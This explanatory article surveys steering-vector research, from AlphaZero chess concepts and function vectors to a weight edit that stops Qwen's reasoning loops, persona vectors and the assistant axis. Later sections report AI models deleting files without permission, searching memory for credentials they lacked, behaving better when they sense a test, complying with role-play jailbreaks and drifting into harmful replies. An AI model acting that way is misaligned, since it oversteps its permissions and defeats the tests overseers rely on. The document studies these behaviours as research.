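Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
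|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the opposing king's defence, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, but solved two of four new ones after studying the solutions.

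Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept across 13 concepts, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it can't be less than about 0.32. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance if the concepts count as independent tests.

It is harder to tell whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just that these puzzles reward surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think that players this strong already look for such moves. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, the concept's examples worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters. If some grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and improved just as much,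 the concept vectors would not explain the gain.

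## Switching on tasks and mathematical reasoning

If a prompt gives a language model the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "early", the model will usually continue with "late". This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, here giving antonyms, is called in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a vector that makes a model do such a task on a new word without any examples. Like the chess skill vector, this vector is the same for every question, so the answers must come from knowledge already in the model. Researchers later steered mathematical reasoning too, and in November 2026 an edit along a single direction raised a small model's score sixfold.

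### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that pass on what the task is. For antonyms, their method has four steps:

1. Run prompts that contain examples of antonyms through the model, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short". The model now gives the right answer much less often.
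3. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Choose the heads that help most across many tasks, and add up their average outputs on the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

The vector for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, comes from 10 of its 448 attention heads. It is added to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, plurals and translation into French.

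| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector recovers, not its overall accuracy on the tasks. On 34 further tasks, with the vectors added and no examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 46.1% and Llama 2 scored 74.2%.

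Unlike most steering vectors, a function vector is computed without subtraction. Averaging the whole activation works badly, raising GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5%. Turner and colleagues had a similar failure when they added "Love" without subtracting "Hate". Using only a few heads may serve the same purpose as subtraction, because it leaves out the many heads whose output has little to do with the task.

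The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Even when the sentence was worded to elicit a synonym, GPT-J gave an antonym 52.7% of the time with the vector.

A simpler explanation is that the vector might only make certain words more probable. When Todd and colleagues applied the model's output step directly to the vector for capital cities, the top words included "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether favouring certain words was enough, they built new vectors that favoured the same 100 words. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, so a list of likely answers may explain much of the vector's effect for capitals but little of it for antonyms.

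Finding antonyms also can't work like the word arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen". Suppose adding v turned the vector for "hot" into the one for "cold", and vice versa. Adding v twice would then lead back to the start, so 2v = 0 and v would do nothing. The vector must therefore specify the task, and later layers must look up the antonym. This fits the finding that the vectors lose most of their effect when added late in the network.

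Function vectors can sometimes be combined. Todd and colleagues made a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

GPT-J got 60% right with this vector, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples and 15% with a function vector taken directly from the task. With vectors built by the same arithmetic, it got only 7% right on the antonym of the last word and 6% on its French translation. When it saw examples, it got 45% right on the translation task.

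### Vectors that bring out reasoning

A hard mathematics problem takes many steps to solve, unlike naming a country's capital. AI companies train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models do much better at mathematics than the base models they start from, which have only learned to predict text. The training might teach the model new ways of reasoning, or it might teach it when to use the ones it already has.

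In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether steering could make base models reason more like reasoning models. They sorted the steps in reasoning models' answers into kinds and made steering vectors that bring out each kind in a base model. Across three base models and four reasoning models, steering recovered up to 91% of the gap between base and reasoning models' mathematics scores while changing only 12% of the tokens.

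This is strong evidence that base models can already carry out most of the individual steps. But 91% is the best result among several combinations of models, and the trained reasoning model helped decide when to apply each vector.

### A small model stuck in loops

A reasoning model sometimes fails because it never finishes its answer. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million parameters, often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93.0% of its answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens, and only 7.9% were correct.

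In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model from OpenAI, to make Qwen better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect Qwen's weights and activations through Python but could not compute gradients. It had practice problems with answers and could run Qwen up to 50 times, on hundreds of problems per run.

The prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no fix. *GPT-6 Astra 爆改 Qwen 大脑* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 85 of the first 96 practice answers Astra checked had run to the limit.

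*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains what Astra did, using the full logs that Takehi and colleagues released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version of the same reasoning that loops. It then computed the mean-difference vector at one layer, looping minus productive, and rescaled it to length one to get a direction, u. This took about 15 minutes.

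### Reversing what the weights write

Instead of adding a vector while the model runs, Astra changed the weights that write along u. The second step in each transformer layer, the one that works on each token separately, ends by multiplying a list of neuron values h by a table of weights W. You can write the result as a sum:

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

Each w is a column of the table. In Qwen it contains 1,024 numbers, the same as the residual stream, and each layer has 3,584 such columns. When a neuron is active, the layer adds a multiple of that neuron's column to the stream. The dot product u·w measures how far the column points towards looping. Astra's edit was

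w' = w − α(u·w)u

If a stands for u·w, then because u has length one, the edited column's component along u is

u·w' = a − αa = (1 − α)a

With α = 1, the column's component along u is zero, so the column no longer pushes the model towards looping. With α = 6, the component is −5a, where a is its original value, so the column pushes away from looping five times as hard as it originally pushed towards it. For example, if u = (1,0) and w = (0.2,0.7), α = 1 gives (0,0.7) and α = 6 gives (−1,0.7). The second number stays the same because the second entry of u is 0.

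Setting α = 1 ablates u through the weights instead of the activations. This is weaker than removing u from the residual stream, because Astra edited only layers 15 and 19, and the other 22 layers could still add components along u.

Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| α = 1 on all 3,584 columns per layer | 33% |
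| α = 2 on the same columns | 43% |
| α = 3 on the same columns | 48% |
| α = 6 on only 64 columns per layer | 55% |

The random direction shows that the gain doesn't come from merely disturbing these layers. Each trial used a new batch of problems, so small differences between rows mean little, but the rise from 9% to 33% and beyond is too large to dismiss. For the final edit, Astra chose the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text. With two layers and 1,024 weights per column, the edit covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

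Reversing the columns probably works better than clearing them because other parts of the model still push it towards the loop. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, had found a similar difference in Google's Gemma 4 models, which get stuck when asked for long lists such as the 88 constellations. In the smallest model, setting three neurons' columns to zero reduced the number of loops from 13 to 4 in 128 answers, while reversing just one neuron's column eliminated them. On new prompts and random seeds, however, the one-neuron edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers, so part of its earlier success came from choosing the neuron using the same prompts that tested it.

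### How much the edit helped

Astra's edit did hold up on new problems. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives these results:

| Measure | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Correct on GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Correct on IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as a required format. Astra's practice problems were all mathematics, so the gain on IFEval is good evidence that the edit deals with looping in general. Barry reran the original and edited models and got similar figures, including a rise from 7.0% to 50.9% on MATH-500.

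The scores in the first row of the table mostly reflect how many answers ended before the limit, which the last row shows. Only 7.0% of the original model's answers did, so it could hardly have scored much above 7.9%, however good its mathematics was. (A few answers that ran to the limit must have counted as correct, since 7.9% is more than 7.0%.) After the edit, 66.9% ended in time. If these included all the correct answers, the model got about 72% of its finished answers right.

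It is less clear how reliably Astra could repeat this. Takehi and colleagues made one attempt at each budget of model runs, and Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that more runs did not always help. With 25 runs, Astra's edit raised the MATH-500 score only to 14.1%, and its IFEval score was 39.9%, down from 49.0% with 10 runs.

Maier also notes that the experiment did not compare Astra's edit with simpler ways to stop loops. One is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong penalty on a Gemma 4 model made 22 of 30 attempts at a program run to the maximum length with increasingly broken code, because code has to repeat tokens. A milder penalty left the code intact, and mild penalties reduced looping in several cases, so one would have been a fair comparison for Astra's edit.

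### Weight-space programming or steering?

Takehi and colleagues present the edit as an example of "weight-space programming", in which a language model works out what a network's weights compute and then rewrites the weights. In their other experiments, Astra used only the 17,253 weights of a small network to identify the game the network had learned to play, and wrote game-playing networks from scratch. They predict that "neural network weights will soon be natively optimized by LLMs".

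Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that the Qwen edit is really activation steering. The algebra supports them. Write x for the residual stream after the original layer has added its output. The edit changes each chosen column by a multiple of u, so the new stream is

x' = x + (v·h)u

where v contains −α(u·w) for each edited column and 0 for every other column. This is the steering formula with u as the vector and v·h as the coefficient. The coefficient of an ordinary steering vector is fixed, but this one depends on the neuron values h, so it differs from token to token.

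Suppose the edited columns would have added 0.5u to the stream during productive reasoning and 1.5u in a loop. With α = 6, the edit adds −3u in the first case and −9u in the second. The push is therefore three times as strong in a loop, without a separate program to detect loops.

TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* shows this in recorded answers. The push is about two to four times as large inside loops as in the rest of the same answer. The recordings cover only four loops and one answer without a loop, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how consistent it is.

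Two software engineers objected to the announcement the next day. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, writes that it treats two different techniques as one. Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have followed the same steps, from the paired texts to the trimming of weights.

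"Steering" describes the method better. Astra found u by running texts through Qwen and subtracting activations, and it used the weights mainly to calculate how much each column wrote along u. This doesn't show that Astra could understand 800 million numbers by reading them. The edit does also change the weights, so anyone can run the edited model without extra steering code.

An AI system did the whole investigation, which was new. Honnibal, though critical, thinks models from a year or two earlier would have failed. Franzen reports that the investigation took 158 turns and 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage.

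Takehi and colleagues didn't compare the edit with ordinary training, so their results can't test the prediction about replacing it. Lazaridis and colleagues did compare the two, using their own edits. In Qwen3.5-4B, a larger relative of the model Astra edited, reversing the columns of 100 neurons reduced the number of repetitive answers from 181 to 104 out of 400. Training the model to prefer text without loops reduced the number to zero. The gap was smaller for answers that ended naturally, which rose from 95 to 166 with the edit and to 189 with training.

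In one of the Gemma models, by contrast, the same kind of training gave no net improvement, though it had far fewer examples to learn from. Clearing three neurons' columns in that model reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 answers.

### Choosing the weights by linear programming

Finding u took Astra minutes, but choosing the columns and α took about eight hours. Barry noticed that this second part is a standard mathematical problem. The aim is to find a v that pushes hard against u at looping tokens and hardly at all at productive ones. The push at token t is v·h, a weighted sum of that token's neuron values, so the conditions are

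v·h ≤ −δ at looping tokens

−ε ≤ v·h ≤ ε at productive tokens

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, Barry looked for the one with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + … . This is a linear program, which fast general methods can solve. As in the search for AlphaZero's concepts, minimising the sum leaves few non-zero entries, so the solution determines which columns to change as well as how much to change each one. In practice, no vector satisfied every condition, so Barry allowed violations but penalised them.

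Barry kept the eight most important columns in each layer and solved the problem again for those. Each solution took about a minute.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, u from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

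The linear program did about as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. For the last row, Barry didn't need a language model to write texts, because a simple repetition detector labeled the tokens in Qwen's own answers. This method still used the two layers Astra had chosen, so it doesn't replace the whole search. Barry also reports that a steering vector does the same job.

Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit in another way, by keeping u and training the vector that sets the strength of the push. They also found that u worked substantially better when it came from Astra's short artificial texts than from Qwen's real answers. In Barry's experiment the artificial texts had only a small advantage, perhaps because the linear program finds better strengths, which make up for a poorer direction.

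One likely reason for the advantage is that Astra's texts are contrast pairs. Both versions contain the same reasoning, so looping is the main difference between them. In a real answer, the looping tokens come later than the productive ones and often belong to harder problems, so the vector can also encode position and difficulty. White had the same problem with blurred photographs and solved it by blurring copies of sharp ones.

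### Releasing an ability and adding one

Editing weights can add an ability, at least to a small network. For the video game Breakout, Astra wrote a network from scratch that scored 517 points on average, compared with 25 for one that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps. Maier explains that Astra first designed a program that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then converted it into weights. The new network therefore contains a method for playing the game, whereas the edit to Qwen contains only a direction and the strength of the push at each neuron, which is enough to stop a loop but not to specify how to solve a problem.

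After Lazaridis and colleagues edited the Gemma 4 models, the two largest repeated themselves word for word less often. On difficult lists, these two still spent thousands of tokens correcting themselves, for instance over the title of one television episode, because they couldn't recall the fact they needed, a gap that the repetition had hidden.

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra try to improve Gemma 3 270M, an older and smaller model that is bad at mathematics but rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.0% with 50 runs, and no number of runs they tried raised it above 7.7%. They conclude that Astra's edit to Qwen removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. A better edit to Gemma may exist, but Qwen's results also support this conclusion, because the number of answers it finished rose enough to account for its whole gain.

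## Character traits in chat models

Astra's edit dealt with one fault in one small model. Companies that offer chat models also worry about broader traits, such as whether a model flatters its users or makes things up. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced an automatic way to turn a written description of a trait into a steering vector. By 2026 Anthropic was using such vectors to examine its own models.

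### From a description to a vector

The vectors that Panickssery and colleagues made for Llama 2 needed hundreds of two-choice questions for each behaviour. A persona vector needs only a description, because language models do most of the remaining work. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied the method to four traits, including evil, which they define as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. It has four steps:

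1. From the description, a language model writes opposed instructions, for example to be evil or to be harmless, and questions that give the trait a chance to show, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard incoherent answers and those that don't follow the instruction.
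4. They average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, and compute the trait's mean-difference vector.

These activations come from whole answers in the model's own words, rather than from a single letter. But while the model writes an evil answer, its attention layers can still attend to the instruction to be evil, so the vector may partly stand for following that instruction.

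Moskvoretskii and colleagues used snapshots of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, to find out when these directions form. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The earliest vectors were roughly 73 degrees from the final ones (a cosine of about 0.3), yet they could still steer the finished chat model. Chat training therefore seems to adjust directions that already exist. The vector for humour, however, still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

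*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the usual method yields no vector for some traits, though a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model can work instead. It also argues that a slider is a poor analogy for steering, partly because the vectors for two traits can interfere with each other.

### Watching for a trait and steering against it

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures a trait by averaging the activations over an answer and taking the dot product of that average with the persona vector. A monitor can take the same dot product using the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model starts its answer.

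Anthropic used persona vectors for both reading and steering in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers took real coding sessions in which an early version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and had the model continue each session from just before that point. Adding vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" characters made it stop to think more often and act destructively less often. Surprisingly, adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions. In unsteered sessions, activations along the first three vectors were lower just before a destructive action than before a pause for thought in similar sessions.

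The same assessment also tested a direction for "unsafe and risky code", found with a sparse autoencoder, on a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked. Both subtracting and adding the direction reduced this searching. When it was subtracted, the model stuck to ordinary methods, and when it was added, the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the direction represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad.

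### Steering during training

Fine-tuning can instil a trait that nobody intended. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, the persona vectors team taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. This also made the model more likely to hallucinate. The team compared subtracting the hallucination vector whenever the finished model answered with adding the vector only during training. For each method, they used the coefficient that brought hallucination back to its original level.

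| Model | New facts right | Hallucination score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% | about 20 |
| After ordinary training | 93% | higher |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% | about 20 |
| Vector added during training | 79% | about 20 |

Adding an unwanted trait's steering vector during training can reduce how much of the trait the model learns. Suppose the training data pull the activations d units along the trait's direction. If the steering vector supplies α of those units, the weights only have to learn the remaining d − α, and only that shift is left when the steering stops.

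Subtracting α from an ordinarily trained model also leaves d − α, so this sum can't explain why the second remedy preserved far more of the new facts. A likely reason is that the rest of the network can adjust to a vector that is present throughout training, but not to one subtracted afterwards. Subtracting the vector afterwards also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while adding it during training hardly changed the score.

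By the same sum, if the data is harmless and d is zero, the weights should learn −α and push the model away from the trait. When the team trained the model on correct medical answers while adding the vectors, the model's scores for sycophancy and hallucination did fall from their usual levels to about zero. MMLU scores again barely changed, but MMLU is multiple-choice, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become too reluctant to answer.

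A developer can instead use persona vectors to find and leave out the training examples that would instil the trait. The developer runs each example through the model and measures how much further the example's answer lies along the trait's direction than the answer the model would have written itself. The comparison matters because training on a model's own answers doesn't shift its output, even if those answers score highly for the trait.

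### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from a few traits to 275 roles, including lawyer, consultant, ghost and leviathan, in three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions for each role, and a judge model filtered out answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations to get a vector for each role and used principal component analysis to find the main ways these vectors differed.

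In all three models, the main dimension ran from fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' usual assistant character lay almost at the consultant end, 0.03 away on a scale where the most extreme roles were 1 apart. On each of the next nine dimensions, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the usual assistant minus the average over the other roles.

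Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round their safety training. The jailbreaks tested told the model to play a character who would give harmful help, and they worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

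### What draws a model away

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The models moved furthest after messages in which users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their experience was like, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress.

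The researchers call this "persona drift". The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, so much of the drift may come from changes of subject rather than a gradual slide. In one conversation, Qwen moved away from the assistant end when told to play someone who deals in inside information, and returned after a series of practical questions.

The further an answer lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more likely the model was to comply with a harmful request in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But the axis measures distance from the assistant persona, which is different from malice. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far away, yet the model complied more often as the demon.

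To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which can be written as

h' = h + max(τ − h·u, 0)u

where u is the axis rescaled to length one and τ is a minimum value. With u = (1,0) and τ = 2, the activation (0.5,1) becomes (2,1), while (3,1) stays as it is. Ordinary steering would have moved both.

Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. But the researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results might be worse on new prompts. A 60% reduction would also leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working, given how often they worked at first.

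The evidence that capping reduces drift in ordinary conversation comes from a handful of replayed examples. In one, Llama without capping ended up endorsing a simulated user's hints at suicide, while with capping it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. None of the three models tested was a frontier or reasoning model.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Training data can pass on a trait that a filter fails to detect. Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on the numbers, the copy also came to prefer owls, an effect they called subliminal learning.

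Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect with a single vector. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, both interpretability researchers, are among the co-authors. The paper compares two mean-difference vectors. For a teacher told to love cats and a student trained on its numbers, they are

v(teacher) = mean[h(original model, told to love cats) − h(original model, neutral instruction)]

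v(student) = mean[h(student, neutral instruction) − h(original model, neutral instruction)]

The student's vector pointed increasingly in the teacher's direction as training went on. In a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Numbers written by the original model did pass the preference on when the researchers steered it with the teacher's vector and gave it no instruction about cats. Adding the student's vector to the original model also produced the preference. Resetting the student's activations along its vector to the original model's values removed over half of the student's preference.

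A student model can learn a preference for cats from numbers generated by a teacher model. A steering vector for that preference changes every prediction the teacher makes, including which digit comes next. The student can learn to imitate those digits by adding a similar vector to its own activations, which also makes it more likely to name cats when someone asks about its favourite animal.

This also explains why the method usually fails between different models. Steering Qwen with its own vectors made it better at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same preferences, but steering another model, OLMo, with OLMo's vectors for those preferences made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. The vectors' effects on numbers depend on accidental features of each network, even if their effects on animal preferences are similar.

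Not all preferences pass from teacher to student. Across 16 animals, the better a vector steered the original model, the more strongly students acquired the preference (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no steering effect, and students did not learn to like those animals. Peacocks looked like an exception until the researchers trained for ten passes through the data instead of two. Students also copied random vectors, which had no recognisable trait.

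The result depends on how the student is trained. Students picked up the preferences with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, but not when the researchers trained all the weights freely. Training also worked with Adam, a standard method that scales the step for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent. The teacher's vector leaves only a small, consistent trace in the gradients, and a few very large gradients can obscure it. Another group reports success with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

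*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) also treats the student's task as recovering a weak signal from noise, which would help explain why demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. It finds that suitably rescaling the gradient makes the recovered direction much more accurate.

In Qwen, the student's vector reproduces only part of the preference for cats, so Blank and colleagues don't claim to explain the whole effect. Their comparison of predictions suggests a way to screen data that looks meaningless. If steering with a trait's vector makes a batch of numbers easier for the model to predict, the batch may carry that trait. They used the comparison to explain the effect and did not test it as a filter.

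### Steering against a sense of being tested

Developers test chat models for misconduct before release, but a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic has tried to measure this effect by subtracting directions associated with being tested. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* described experiments with 14 such directions, ten from a sparse autoencoder and four from contrast pairs, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

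The main test had 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote over 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made it write this less often, and subtracting some of the directions raised the rate of misbehavior to as much as 8% or 9%. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

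As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder directions of the same length as the other autoencoder directions and saw no misconduct. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would cause misconduct. The control is less informative about the contrast-pair vectors because their lengths weren't standardised.

Steering may also have changed more than the model's sense of being tested. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without visible reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the vector might have impaired the model's reasoning. Misconduct rose from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in others about financial crime.

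In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a closer control, vectors made from pairs of neutral sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It compared their effects with those of four vectors that stood for being tested. Only one of the four, which contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, clearly increased misconduct, and the increase was moderate. It appeared in simulated conversations run by another model, mostly as greater willingness to go along with harmful requests. Blackmail and sabotage stayed near zero in separate tests. Scores on a biology test didn't change, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its abilities.

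In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two interpretations from Anthropic. One is that the model may be more likely to assist with misuse in real use than in tests. The other is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right.

Steering also didn't remove the model's awareness that the scenarios were tests. In the blackmail test, it nearly eliminated remarks about being tested. But when the researchers used a second model to translate activations into words, the translations still showed signs of test awareness in a fairly high share of the steered transcripts.

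The results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview were similar. Anthropic subtracted three new vectors, again with neutral sentences as controls, and each subtraction moderately increased misconduct. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

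Vectors made from neutral sentences may still change a model's behaviour. The news site gentic.news reports a replication on the open model GLM-5 that casts doubt on using unrelated vectors as a baseline. The account is second-hand, but if one unrelated vector can change behaviour, a handful of them is too few for a control.

### Tests outside Anthropic

Researchers can check the method more directly on a model whose behaviour in ordinary use they already know. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add notes on data types to its code more often during tests than in ordinary use. They then used a steering vector to make it behave in tests as it did in ordinary use. They had computed the vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector didn't rely on examples of the behaviour they wanted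 to remove.

Other results are less encouraging. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also uses a model trained to give a telltale sign when it detects a test. Telling the model in the prompt that it wasn't being evaluated almost eliminated the sign, and steering vectors were less effective. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering towards test awareness made several open models talk about it more, but the largest effect in one model was over three times the largest effect in a bigger model of the same family. At some strengths and layers, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers.

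The two directions of steering can also have unequal effects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while increasing it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model mentioned tests in only 0.8% of its answers before steering, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

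### Steering in a released product

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a different use of steering, in a model for customers. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company planned to stop Claude Fable 5 from helping to develop frontier AI models by altering some queries and steering the model, without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objects to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, after researchers protested. Queries that trigger the restriction now go to an older model, and the user can see the switch.

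## Ways of finding a direction compared

Each row of this table gives one experiment from one of the eight cases.

| Case | Network | Contrast | Method | Place | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | Autoencoder for faces | Smiling and unsmiling faces | Mean difference | Latent code | Convincing pictures, but no count; as a classifier, right for 87% of faces |
| Sentiment | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Positive and negative film-review sentences | Gradient training | Residual stream, one layer | Flipped 53.5% of answers on real reviews |
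| Truth | Alpaca, 7 billion | True and false answers | Mean difference | 48 attention heads | Score for true and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1% |
| Maze | Game-playing policy, 3.5 million | One maze with and without cheese | Single subtraction | Layer about halfway through | Median probability of moving towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 |
| Text | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | Questions followed by opposite answers | Mean difference | Layer 13, all tokens after the prompt | Probability of a corrigible answer rose from 0.64 to 0.91 |
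| Chess | Transformer, 50 million | Games by strong and weak players | Mean difference | Several layers | Win rate after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Looping and productive reasoning | Mean difference | Weights of layers 15 and 19 | MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Character | Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | Usual assistant and other roles | Mean difference | 8 of 64 and 16 of 80 layers | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks |

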